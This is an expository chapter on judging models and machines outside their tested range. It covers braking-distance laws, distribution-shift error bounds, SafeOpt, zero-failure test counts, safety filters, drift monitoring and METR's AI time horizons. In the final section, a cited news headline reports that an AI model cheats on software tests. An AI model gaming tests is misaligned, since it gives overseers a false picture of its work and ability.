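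### Known physical laws

A physical law can fix the form of the function and leave only a few constants to fit. If a lorry's brakes exert a constant force, its braking distance is proportional to the square of its speed. A lorry that needs 20 metres to stop from 60 km/h would then need 8.9 metres from 40 km/h and 45 metres from 90 km/h. A straight line through the values at 40 and 60 km/h would give only 37 metres from 90 km/h. If the braking force is uncertain by 5%, the distance is uncertain by about 5% at every speed, so the relative error does not grow with extrapolation.

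Engelke and colleagues cite several studies in which weather models learned from data did worse than physical models on record-breaking events, which is some evidence that physics helps beyond the range of the data. But using a fixed physical relation does not always help. In the shipping study, models that estimated the effect of speed did better on some held-out speeds than models that kept the official relation.

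The analyst can also combine a law with a slope limit on whatever the law leaves out. Let h be the change in the outcome that the law predicts between the measured input and the new one, and let R be the steepest slope of the remaining part. Then

f(x) ≤ y + E + h + R·d(x, x₀)

In the earlier example, a total slope of up to 70 gave a bound of 103, above the limit of 100. If a law predicts a rise of 8 and the remainder changes by at most 10 per unit, the bound is 80 + 2 + 8 + 3 = 93, and the analyst can certify the input. The analyst has to defend both the law and the maximum slope of the remainder, but engineers often know more about these than about the steepest slope of the whole relation.

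Independent experiments under the new conditions are the best support for a law, even if they used other machines. For the lorry, these could be tests of the same type of brake from 90 km/h. A stop from that speed puts 2.25 times as much energy into the brakes as one from 60 km/h, and hot brakes can lose force. If they did, the braking distance would exceed 45 metres, even though the law fitted every stop from 60 km/h or below.

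## Estimating error in the new region from unlabelled inputs

Engineers often have inputs from a new region long before they have outcomes. Suppose a factory photographs every weld, and a classifier (a predictor that assigns each input to a class) labels the weld sound or faulty. Checking a label requires cutting the weld open. When the factory starts a second production line, it soon has thousands of new photographs but no outcomes. A check on the inputs can show that these photographs differ from those used to train the classifier. Several methods go further and try to estimate the classifier's error, the share of welds on the new line that it misclassifies.

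### The domain-adaptation bound

The best-known theoretical result is a bound by Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to any classifier h from a fixed family:

new error of h ≤ old error of h + D + λ

D measures how much the old and new inputs differ, based on how often classifiers in the family disagree on them. Each pair of classifiers disagrees on some share of the new inputs and some share of the old inputs, and D is the largest gap between these two shares over all pairs in the family. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new error that any one classifier in the family achieves.

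To prove the bound, let g be the best shared classifier. On a new input, h can be wrong only if g is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement on new inputs exceeds their disagreement on old inputs by at most D, and they can disagree on an old input only if at least one of them is wrong there. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Suppose h misclassifies 4% of the old welds, D is 0.15, and the best shared classifier misclassifies 1% of old welds and 2% of new ones, so λ is 3%. The error of h on the new welds is then at most 4 + 15 + 3 = 22%. The factory can estimate the old error from labelled data and D from photographs alone, although estimating D requires a search over all pairs of classifiers, which is often impractical. It cannot measure λ, because λ includes an error on the new welds, which have no labels.

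Suppose every new photograph is darker than every old one, and the family includes rules that change their verdict at a chosen brightness. The rules "always sound" and "faulty if darker than any old photograph" disagree on every new input and on no old one. D is then 1, and the bound exceeds 100% for every h. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) point out in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that such bounds are vacuous whenever the family can separate the two regions perfectly, and that they are usually vacuous in practice.

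The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose photographs from the two lines look exactly alike, but a new alloy reverses their meaning, so that features of a sound weld now indicate a faulty one. Then D is 0, but the error rises from 4% on the old line to 96% on the new one. The bound still holds because λ is 1. An analyst who left λ out because it could not be measured would report an error of at most 4%.

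Some training methods try to reduce D by learning features whose distribution is the same in both regions. Arjovsky explains that this can backfire, because if cows are more common in one set of photographs than in the other, the method has to discard the information that identifies cows. Suppose 10% of welds are faulty on the old line and 40% on the new one. A classifier built on matched features flags the same share q of welds on both lines, so its error rates are at least |q − 0.10| and |q − 0.40|, which add up to at least 0.30. Matching the features therefore reduces D to zero but raises λ to at least 0.30.

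### Why no estimator works for every shift

Avoiding the unobservable term requires an assumption about the shift, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They suppose that the analyst knows the old distribution of inputs and outcomes perfectly, and also the new distribution of inputs. If the classifier can be any function, its new error is identifiable only if this knowledge and the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible relation between new inputs and outcomes.

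Suppose two relations between inputs and faults, A and B, are both consistent with the available data. A classifier that predicts "faulty" wherever A makes a fault more probable than B does, and "sound" elsewhere, is more accurate under A than under B. Its error therefore cannot be determined without knowing which relation holds, so estimating the error of an arbitrary classifier is as hard as finding the best predictor for the new region.

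Covariate shift with full overlap satisfies the condition, because the old relation applies to every new input. Label shift, in which the shares of the classes change but each class looks the same as before, also satisfies it. But the two assumptions can give different error estimates from the same data. Suppose 10% of old welds are faulty, and a dark seam appears on 90% of faulty welds and 10% of sound ones. A classifier that calls every dark seam faulty has an error of 10%. On the new line, half of the seams are dark.

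- Under label shift, half of the new welds must be faulty, and the classifier's error is still 10%.
- Under covariate shift, a dark seam still means a fault only half the time, and the error is about 26%.

The photographs are identical in both cases, so a method that gives the right answer under one assumption is wrong under the other. Garg and colleagues conclude from their result that no single method of estimating accuracy works for all kinds of shift. Every estimator relies on an assumption, even if its inventors did not state it.

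### Thresholded confidence and disagreement between networks

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which is simple to add to an existing classifier. A classifier usually assigns a probability to each class, and its confidence is the largest of these probabilities.

1. Compute the confidence on held-out old inputs and find the threshold below which the share of inputs equals the old error.
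2. Compute the confidence on the new inputs. The share below the same threshold is the estimated new error.

If the classifier misclassifies 80 of 1,000 held-out welds, the threshold is the confidence level that 80 of those 1,000 fall below, say 0.71. If 190 of 1,000 new photographs have a confidence below 0.71, the estimated error rate is 19%. The number of cases below the threshold has to match the number of mistakes, but they need not be the same cases. The method assumes that the two numbers will still match after the shift.

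A second method trains the same network twice with different random seeds and estimates the error as the share of new inputs on which the two networks disagree. It misses every mistake that both networks make in the same way.

The 2022 tests compared these estimates with the true error on labelled benchmarks, mostly of images. The table gives the average gap in percentage points. For thresholded confidence, it uses the version that recalibrates the class probabilities on old data, then scores confidence by the spread of all of them.

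| Shift | Thresholded confidence | Disagreement of two networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| Satellite images | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Amazon product reviews | 1.6 | 17.9 |
| Broad classes of object, same subtypes as in training (four datasets) | 4.2 to 10.3 | 9.9 to 16.6 |
| Broad classes of object, new subtypes (four datasets) | 6.6 to 18.3 | 20.6 to 29.6 |

Both methods did worst when the classifier was trained on some subtypes of a class and tested on others. Of these tests, this one is the closest to a region without data.

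A simplified model in the same paper helps explain the pattern. One feature determines the class, and a second is correlated with it. If only the correlation changes, thresholded confidence estimates the new error correctly. If the range of the first feature narrows towards the boundary between the classes, the error estimate is too low.

Confidence can also rise with distance from the data. The logistic curve that gives a 0.82 chance of O-ring damage at 31°F gives 0.99 at 0°F. If the curve is used as a classifier, its confidence is higher at 0°F, so its estimated error would be lower there, although no flight took place within 50 degrees of that temperature.

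### Searching for a classifier that disagrees

Rosenfeld and Garg aim for an upper bound on the new error instead of a best estimate. For classifiers h and g, they define the disagreement discrepancy Δ(h, g) as the share of new inputs on which the two disagree minus the share of old inputs on which they disagree. If g were the truth, disagreement would be the same as error, so

new error of h = old error of h + Δ(h, truth)

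Since the truth is unknown, they train a second classifier, called the critic, to agree with h on old inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on new ones. They then assume that the truth has no larger discrepancy from h than the critic has. With n_old labelled old inputs and n_new unlabelled new ones, both kept out of training, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

new error ≤ old error + Δ(h, critic) + √( (n_old + 4·n_new)·ln(1/δ) / (2·n_old·n_new) )

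The first two terms on the right are measured from samples. Suppose h misclassifies 8% of old welds, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of old photographs and 20% of new ones. The first two terms then add up to 8% + (20% − 3%) = 25%. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new photographs and δ = 1%, the sampling margin is 11 points and the bound is 36%. With 10,000 of each, the bound falls to 28%.

The critic has to be simple. If it could be any function, it could agree with h on every old input and disagree on every new one outside the tested region, as in the argument with two functions. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear functions of the network's internal features or of its final outputs. They then assume that the truth is no worse for h than the worst of these critics. They note that this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error, so the theorem gives no independent evidence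 that the bound will hold.

Their evidence comes from shifts in eleven image datasets.

| Method | Average gap from the true error | Share of shifts on which the true error was no higher than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, without a threshold | 10.6 points | 12% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Discrepancy, from final outputs | 15.0 points | 99% |
| The same, without the sampling margin | 8.3 points | 76% |
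| Discrepancy, from internal features | 28.1 points | 100% |

The last column matters more for a safety decision. Thresholded confidence was closest on average, but it underestimated the error on 70% of shifts and tended to fall further short as the true error grew. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried to correct the older estimators with an adjustment learned on ten datasets and applied to the eleventh. The corrected estimates were somewhat less reliable than intended and had larger average gaps than the discrepancy method.

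These figures leave out networks trained to make the two regions look alike. For those, the bound from final outputs held on only 75% of shifts, because their training removes the differences that a critic relies on. The results on other networks are impressive, but they come from only eleven separate datasets, and the researchers preferred the final-output version after comparing versions on these same benchmarks. Even if a factory's shift were exchangeable with the eleven datasets, the chance that it would violate the bound by more than any of them did could be as high as 1 in 12.

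In a later and broader test, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten estimators, including thresholded confidence, on 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. The estimates ranked performance well under synthetic corruptions such as added blur, which earlier studies had mostly used, but generally failed under natural shifts. Ranking performance is easier than estimating the size of the error, so the low errors reported in 2022 are best read as results for those particular datasets. The benchmark did not include the disagreement discrepancy.

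### Accuracy on the line

Another approach looks for a pattern across many models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on old data. On many benchmarks the points lay close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a·Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. For 1,060 models that classify small photographs (CIFAR-10), tested on a newly collected set, the line explained 99.5% of the variation. Changing the architecture, the tuning or the amount of training data moved models along the line but rarely off it.

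Accuracy can fall substantially even when the line fits perfectly. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) give a = 0.842 and b = −0.216 for one version of this shift. With these values, a model with 5% error on old data has about 12% error on new data.

Finding the line's a and b also requires labelled new data. Baek and colleagues found a way to avoid this requirement for neural networks. They measured how often pairs of networks agreed on old and on new inputs, which requires no labels. When accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. An analyst can therefore fit the agreement line, check that the fit is tight, and use it to estimate each network's accuracy on new inputs from its accuracy on old ones. On datasets with a tight fit, their method's average error was at most 2 points.

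The agreement and accuracy lines do not match exactly, even when both fit very well. On CIFAR-10.2, another newly collected set, each line explained at least 99.6% of the variation. But for a network with a 5% error on old data, the agreement line gives a new error of 12%, while the accuracy line gives 16%. For other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, the slopes and intercepts do not match, so the method is not justified for them.

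Miller and colleagues explain the line by analysing a case with two classes, each a round cloud of points in d dimensions. The shift moves the clouds closer together or further apart, changes their spread, and displaces them in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction a linear classifier relies on, so the displacement hardly affects the classifier. With 95% probability, the deviation from the line is at most a constant times √(7.4/d). The square root is 0.009 for 100,000 dimensions and 0.96 for eight. The theory therefore gives little support for relying on the line for a machine with eight sensors, particularly if its operators push it in one chosen direction, such as towards colder weather.

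### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues reported exceptions to their own finding. Models that detected tumours in tissue images with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals had accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Baek and colleagues found that agreement was also scattered on these data, so an analyst who ran their check would have had reason not to use the line.

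The relation between accuracy on old data and accuracy on new data can even reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the class, and corrupted the labels with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher accuracy on old data went with lower accuracy on new data. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, even with the misleading clue, and positive but weaker when the networks stopped short of fitting every noisy label.

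Memorising wrong labels plausibly has this effect because the relevant features indicate the right label, so the network has to give weight to irrelevant features to fit the wrong one. These weights may do little harm on old inputs, but they can change the prediction when many irrelevant features shift against them. In a linear simulation with noisy labels, more training data raised accuracy on old data but lowered it on new data. Maintenance records with wrongly entered faults could cause the same problem for a predictor flexible enough to fit them all.

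Misleading clues also make held-out scores less reliable when the exceptions are rare. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares methods for stopping classifiers from relying on such clues. In all but one of its datasets, the minority groups had only two examples each. Validation scores greatly overestimated test performance, and on datasets with more complex clues, selecting by them sometimes gave the wrong settings. A candidate that guesses at random gets both examples right one time in four, so the candidate with the best score may have been lucky.

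A close linear fit across a whole benchmark can hide a reversed trend in part of it. As *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes, average accuracy may be high while accuracy on some subgroups is unacceptably low. For example, if 90% of new welds are ordinary and 10% join a new alloy, a predictor could have high average accuracy but perform poorly on the new alloy.

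| Classifier | Old accuracy | New accuracy, ordinary welds | New accuracy, new alloy | New accuracy, all welds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 70% | 83.5% |
| B | 95% | 92% | 40% | 86.8% |

Across all welds on the new line, the classifier with the better old score is also the better one, but it makes twice as many mistakes on the new alloy as the other. If many classifiers followed this pattern, the trend of new scores against old scores would slope upwards for all welds and downwards for the new alloy.

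### Choosing a model and making a safety claim

The line is a reasonable basis for choosing among neural networks if their agreement on the actual new inputs follows a tight line, they have not memorised noisy labels, and no small group of inputs matters much more than the rest. The factory has to pick a classifier anyway, and under these conditions accuracy in the old region is probably its best guide. If that guide is wrong, the factory has a worse classifier than it could have had, which is tolerable as long as nobody has relied on a particular error rate.

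The agreement check can be most reassuring when a safety claim is false. Suppose a haulage firm has several networks that predict whether a lorry will stop within 50 metres, and it then fits cheaper brake pads. Speeds and loads don't change, so each pair of networks agrees exactly as often on new inputs as on old ones. Plotting new agreement against old gives a perfect diagonal, and the estimated new error equals the old error, although many lorries now need more than 50 metres to stop. Thresholded confidence gives the same estimate, and a critic finds no discrepancy because the two sets of inputs are alike.

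A high estimate deserves more attention than a low one. If a simple critic fits the old labels about as well as the factory's classifier but gives a different answer on 40% of the new photographs, the old data do not show which of the two is right about those welds. The factory then has good reason to cut some of those welds open before relying on either.

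## Extending the tested region by further tests and monitoring

Each weld that the factory cuts open gives it an outcome from the new line, and enough of these outcomes turn an untested region into a tested one. Cutting a weld harms nobody, but some other tests are dangerous. The bus company can find out how far its buses go at −25°C by sending one out on a morning that cold, but this could strand the passengers. It needs a way to choose safe tests that still extend the tested region.

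### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, proposed SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the input with the highest value of an unknown function f without testing any input where f is below a safety limit h. The user supplies a Gaussian process, a slope limit L and a starting set of inputs known to be safe. SafeOpt then repeats four steps.

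1. For every input x, it computes an interval from ℓ(x) to u(x) that should contain f(x). This is the Gaussian process's prediction plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation, cut down to the part that also lies in all earlier intervals for x.
2. It certifies every input x′ for which some already certified x satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between them.
3. It lists the certified inputs worth testing. An input qualifies if a value as high as u(x) would certify something new, or if it could still be the best input of all.
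4. It tests the listed input with the widest interval and adds the outcome to the data.

Suppose f has a slope of at most L and a kernel norm below a known limit, the noise is bounded, and the starting set is safe. Sui and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, every test in the whole run is safe. The algorithm also comes within any chosen error ε of the best input it can reach safely. It may never reach safe inputs on the far side of an unsafe gap.

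They also tried SafeOpt on recorded muscle responses of rats to 126 settings of a spinal stimulator. It very rarely picked a setting whose response was below the limit, whereas a standard algorithm without the safety rule soon did. However, they had fitted the kernel to experimental data from the same application, and the first person to use SafeOpt in a new application would not have such data.

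### Extending a bus service to colder mornings

Suppose the bus route is 120 km long, and the range of a bus changes by at most 4 km per degree. At −5°C, the company estimates the range at 154 km with a margin of error of 4 km, so the lower limit is 150 km, which is 30 km more than the length of the route. The range can't fall by more than 30 km over the next 7.5 degrees of cooling, so the company can certify the route down to −12.5°C. When a morning is that cold, the company runs the route, estimates the range from the charge left in the battery, and repeats the calculation.

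| Temperature tested | Estimated range | Lower limit | Spare range | Certified down to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5°C | 154.0 km | 150.0 km | 30.0 km | −12.5°C |
| −12.5°C | 142.0 km | 138.0 km | 18.0 km | −17.0°C |
| −17.0°C | 134.8 km | 130.8 km | 10.8 km | −19.7°C |
| −19.7°C | 130.5 km | 126.5 km | 6.5 km | −21.3°C |

The slope limit and the data at −5°C alone guarantee a range of only 150 − 4 × 20 = 70 km at −25°C. The new tests show that the range actually falls by 1.6 km per degree, so the company has to assume the worst slope only between tests.

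The steps get shorter as the spare range shrinks. With a 4 km margin of error, the certified limit never gets past −23.75°C, although the buses could complete the route down to −26.25°C. If repeated runs at each temperature reduce the margin to 1 km, the certified limit can approach −25.6°C, and it reaches −25°C after the company has tested at six temperatures below −5°C.

The slope limit is still needed with these tests. If the battery's software cuts the power at −15°C, the test at −12.5°C will look normal, and the next one will strand the bus. Smaller steps don't help against a sudden jump, because one of them must eventually cross it.

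### The flight envelope

A flight envelope is the set of conditions, such as combinations of speed and altitude, in which an aircraft can fly safely. Engineers usually determine the conventional envelope from flight tests, according to *Probabilistic Flight Envelope Estimation with Application to Unstable Overactuated Aircraft* (2020). Test crews begin with conditions they expect to be safe and move outwards in steps. One danger is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can break a wing. At each speed, engineers measure how quickly vibrations die away, and they clear the next speed only if this damping leaves enough margin. The procedure resembles SafeOpt but uses a model of the aircraft and the engineers' judgement instead of a fixed slope limit.

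*Real-Time Flight Test Maneuver Selection with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes the usual test card, a list of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres that engineers fix before the flight. They use the measurements to spot-check a model's predictions, but cannot change the card when the measurements show where the model is most uncertain. The paper proposes using a Gaussian process to direct the tests towards uncertain conditions. The most uncertain conditions often lie outside the tested region, so such a method also needs a safety rule like SafeOpt's second step.

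Simulations can cross a flutter boundary without danger. To map one, *How the elastic axis folds the transonic flutter boundary* (2026) fits a Gaussian process to simulated damping and runs further simulations where the location of the zero-damping line is most uncertain. It then calibrates the uncertainty on independent simulations. Engineers could use such a map to plan flights, but its uncertainty is calibrated only for the simulator.

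### Later corrections to SafeOpt's guarantee

The multiplier in SafeOpt's first step is the square root of

2B + 300·γ·ln³(t/δ)

where B limits the squared norm of f, γ measures how much t tests can reveal about the function, and δ is the accepted risk of failure. Even with γ = 1, t = 10 and δ = 5%, the multiplier is over 200. An interval of 200 standard deviations on each side would rarely certify anything new, which is why programmers guessed much smaller multipliers. Fiedler and colleagues, who showed how often such a guess leads to unsafe tests, infer that the 2015 experiments also relied on one. An engineer cannot tune the multiplier by trial and error, because the errors would be unsafe tests.

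Newer formulas give usable intervals but still require a limit on the norm. Other versions drop the slope limit, including the one that *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses to tune the controllers of small drones. Safety then depends entirely on the Gaussian process and its settings. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites safety violations caused by wrong settings. Many researchers have therefore fixed the settings in advance, but the review notes that it is not always clear how to find them for a truly unknown function.

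Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, an algorithm that separates safety from the search. It certifies an input if the lower bound given by the slope limit and a limit on the measurement error is at least h. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which certified input to test next, so a bad model can waste tests but cannot make them unsafe. The bus table follows the same rule if no measurement is wrong by more than 4 km. LoSBO did well in simulations, but there is no proof that it will find the best reachable input. For safety-critical tests this tradeoff seems worthwhile, because an engineer can justify a slope limit from physics more easily than a norm.

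More recent variants keep some of the old requirements. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows more general noise but still uses the norm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves that each test is safe with high probability, provided the user supplies a safe starting set.

### How many tests without a failure

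A bus with enough range may still fail to complete its route because of a traffic jam or a faulty heater. The company has to count failures over many trips to learn how often this happens.

If each test fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 2,995, that chance is just under 5%, and a larger p makes it smaller. So 2,995 independent tests without a failure, drawn from the conditions of use, give 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000.

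| Failure probability to rule out | Tests needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The number of tests needed is roughly three divided by the claimed failure probability, so a claim of 1 in a million needs about three million tests. This calculation requires no slope limit, kernel or predictor, which makes it attractive for a safety claim.

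The test is hard to pass, even for a good machine. A machine with a true failure probability of 1 in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure, and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance. A plan that allows one failure needs 4,742 tests, and the analyst has to choose that plan before testing starts. If engineers change the design after a failure, the earlier tests no longer count because they tested a different machine.

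Independence is also easy to overstate, since 3,000 trips by one bus in one winter provide much less evidence about other buses than 3,000 independent tests would.

### When the mix of conditions changes

Suppose that the machine passed its 2,995 tests but now works in a different mix of conditions. Let F be the set of conditions in which it fails. If each of them is at most five times as frequent in use as in the tests, then

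P_use(F) ≤ 5·P_test(F)

because the same inequality holds for each condition in F and the probabilities add up. The bound of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 200. To keep it at 1 in 1,000 in use, the analyst would have to show a failure probability below 1 in 5,000 in the tests, which takes 14,978 tests without a failure. Since nobody knows in advance which conditions cause failures, the factor of five has to hold for every condition that might.

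For conditions that never occur in the tests, the factor is infinite, so there is no bound. If such conditions make up 2% of use and the factor of five holds for the rest, the overall bound is 0.5% + 2% = 2.5%. For a single launch at an untested temperature, the untested share is 100%, so the bound stays at 100% however many launches succeed in warm weather.

An analyst who doesn't know how often each operating condition will occur in use can choose a test mix that limits how much the bound on the failure rate can grow. Suppose the pump runs only at low or full speed, and half of the tests take place at each. Neither speed can be more than twice as frequent in use as in the tests, so a bound of 1 in 1,000 becomes at most 1 in 500 for any future mix. With ten conditions tested equally often, the bound grows by a factor of at most ten. This assumes that the pump fails as often under each condition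 in use as in the tests. New bearings could change that, and the old tests would then provide no bound.

### Certifying a controller on its own trajectories

When a predictor helps to control a machine, its decisions change the mix of conditions in which the machine operates. For example, a car that brakes early meets other cars at different speeds and distances than a car that brakes late does. States recorded under one controller are therefore not exchangeable with states that will occur under another.

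The problem affects safety filters. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety filter as a monitor that checks each action the ordinary controller proposes, a fallback controller, and a rule for intervening. The machine stays safe if it starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe, the filter blocks every action that fails the check, and the fallback's actions always pass. These conditions may not hold when engineers learn the monitor and the fallback from data.

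Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, studied a simulated car that overtakes another while a third approaches. A neural network estimates how much margin the car would keep if the fallback took over. The researchers compared this estimate with the margin the fallback actually kept on 10,000 calibration states, and used conformal prediction to find an allowance for overestimates. The fallback takes over when the estimated margin is no larger than the allowance.

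The allowance affects when the fallback takes over and therefore which states the car visits, so the calibration states no longer represent the states visited in use. The researchers therefore add a second phase. They fix the complete system, draw N starting states from the distribution expected in use, run the system from each, and count the k runs that end in failure. Because these runs use the deployed controller, the count already includes the controller's effect on which states the car visits.

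Tabbara and colleagues describe the probability of a safe run by a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. Once the system is fixed, this probability is a single unknown number, so a reader should not take the distribution too literally. But its 5% point equals the exact 95% lower limit from the binomial distribution. With no failures, this limit gives the same sample sizes as the table above.

Each setup was tested in 50 simulated runs. With the ordinary controller alone, the car hit another car or left the road in 46% of them. With a filter based on a single network, this violation rate ranged from 2% to 22% across five networks, and with a filter that combined all five it was 4%. The combined filter's two violations are compatible with a true rate of up to 12%, and the best single filter's one violation with a rate of up to 9%, so there were too few runs to tell whether the combined filter is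 worse. More runs would narrow these limits, but they would not cover drivers who accelerate or swerve, because the other two cars in the simulation kept constant speeds after the start.

### Falling back to a simpler controller

In these trials, the network with the largest allowance had the most violations, even though a larger allowance makes the fallback take over earlier. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this to the fallback's training, in which it had taken over only when the car was about to enter a dangerous state. Earlier switches put it in states it had not learned to handle. Engineers should therefore test a fallback in the states in which the monitor will activate it.

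A simpler controller makes this easier, because engineers can often work out its behaviour from physics. For a lorry, the fallback could be to brake fully in a straight line. If the lorry needs 45 metres to stop from 90 km/h, and travels another 25 metres during the second the monitor takes to react, the monitor must detect danger at least 70 metres from an obstacle. A check that is reliable only within 50 metres would detect it too late.

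The fallback should also not depend on whatever has changed. Full braking is a sound response to a faulty camera, but if the brake pads are worn, a lower speed limit would be better. Stopping is not always safe either. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so it needs a fallback state that it can maintain until it lands or a pilot takes over.

### How quickly monitoring detects a change

A monitor can also compare the error rate in use with the rate the certificate allows, which reveals large changes quickly. After the haulage firm changes its brake pads, about 90% of stops fall outside the old 95% intervals. If those intervals still held, three misses in a row would occur by chance in only one of every 8,000 sets of three stops.

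Small changes take much longer to detect. Suppose a classifier's error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%. A single comparison with a 5% risk of a false alarm needs about 540 checked outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If staff check one case in twenty, the classifier handles about 10,800 cases in that time and makes about 270 more errors than it would have at the old rate. Testing more often does not remove the delay, because each test adds a chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent comparisons with a 5% risk each give at least one false alarm 64% of the time, so the analyst has to use a stricter threshold, which requires more outcomes.

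Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured these delays for a selective predictor, which answers only when its confidence score is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. In their main example, a classifier identifies what a user wants from a digital assistant. They aimed for at least 90% precision (the share of given answers that are correct) and chose the threshold with an exact binomial test on fresh labelled requests. They then simulated two kinds of change, with five trained classifiers and 30 repetitions for each.

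In one case, the share of requests outside the assistant's scope rose to 30%, and precision under the old threshold fell to 0.753. Reweighting the old data with the exact ratios raised precision to 0.935, but the system answered only 46% of requests. With estimated ratios, it answered 69% of requests, but its precision of 0.867 missed the target.

In the other, they turned a fraction of the confident correct answers into errors and left the requests unchanged. This is a conditional shift, so weights based on the requests could not correct for it.

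| Confident correct answers turned into errors | Result |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | Monitoring detected only 11.3% of such shifts within 2,000 probes |
| 5% | Fresh labels restored precision to 0.913, but the system answered only 52% of requests, about half as many as before |
| 10% | No repetition obtained a certificate, so the system abstained on every request |

The monitor had labels for 5% of the requests and tested two signals at 40 checkpoints, with a correction for repeated testing. The result at 10% is probably unavoidable, because about one in ten of even the most confident answers was then wrong, so no threshold could bring the error rate clearly below 10%.

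The number of labels needed also rises steeply as the true error rate approaches the limit. When the limit is 10% and the true rate is 5%, a single certificate at 95% confidence needs 179 answered examples for an 80% chance of success. Fifty simultaneous certificates need 450 examples each, or 13,407 each if the true rate is 9%. A small shift can therefore leave a system's error rate below the limit but too close to it to certify with the labels available.

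The shifts in this study were artificial and came from one collection of requests, so the exact percentages will not apply to other systems. Other systems will still have a delay, because it comes from the number of outcomes needed to detect a small change.

### Recalibrating after a known change

The haulage firm's workshop knows when it fits new pads, so the firm need not wait for a statistical alarm. Before the lorries return to service, the firm can make 19 test stops with the new pads, at speeds and loads drawn from normal use, and take the largest error as the new half-width. If future stops are exchangeable with these, the intervals again have a 95% coverage guarantee, on average over such sets of tests.

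With pads that add 5 metres to every stop, the largest of the 19 errors would typically be about 8 metres. The firm could make further stops to correct the predictor, after which the intervals would return to about plus or minus 3 metres. It would have to set the width of those intervals using separate stops from the ones used for the correction.

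## Forecasts and monitors of AI models outside the tested range

A haulage firm can make 19 test stops in an afternoon, but outcomes are much harder to collect for an AI model's behaviour when the untested cases are tasks that would take a person weeks, a model that nobody has trained yet, or conversations unlike any in the labelled data. Researchers predict behaviour in all three cases by fitting a curve or a classifier to the data they have.

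### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

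The task set METR used until mid-2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person between one second and 30 hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR usually timed paid professionals and averaged the times of their successful attempts, but it relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks.

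In a technical note from March, METR (2026) gives the fitted curve, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model is the same logistic regression used for the O-ring data, with the logarithm of task length in place of temperature. The 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β).

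For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon h was 12 hours and the 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which makes β about 0.59. The curve then gives 98% success on one-minute tasks, 46% on 16-hour tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. The part of the curve below 37% therefore lies beyond the longest task.

### Readings near the longest tasks

METR estimated the task-completion time horizon of the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* in The Decoder. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since 8 May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set.

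Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If a model completes three of them, its true rate on such tasks could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. If it completes all five, the 95% lower limit is 55%, and the results set no upper limit on the point at which its success rate falls to 50%.

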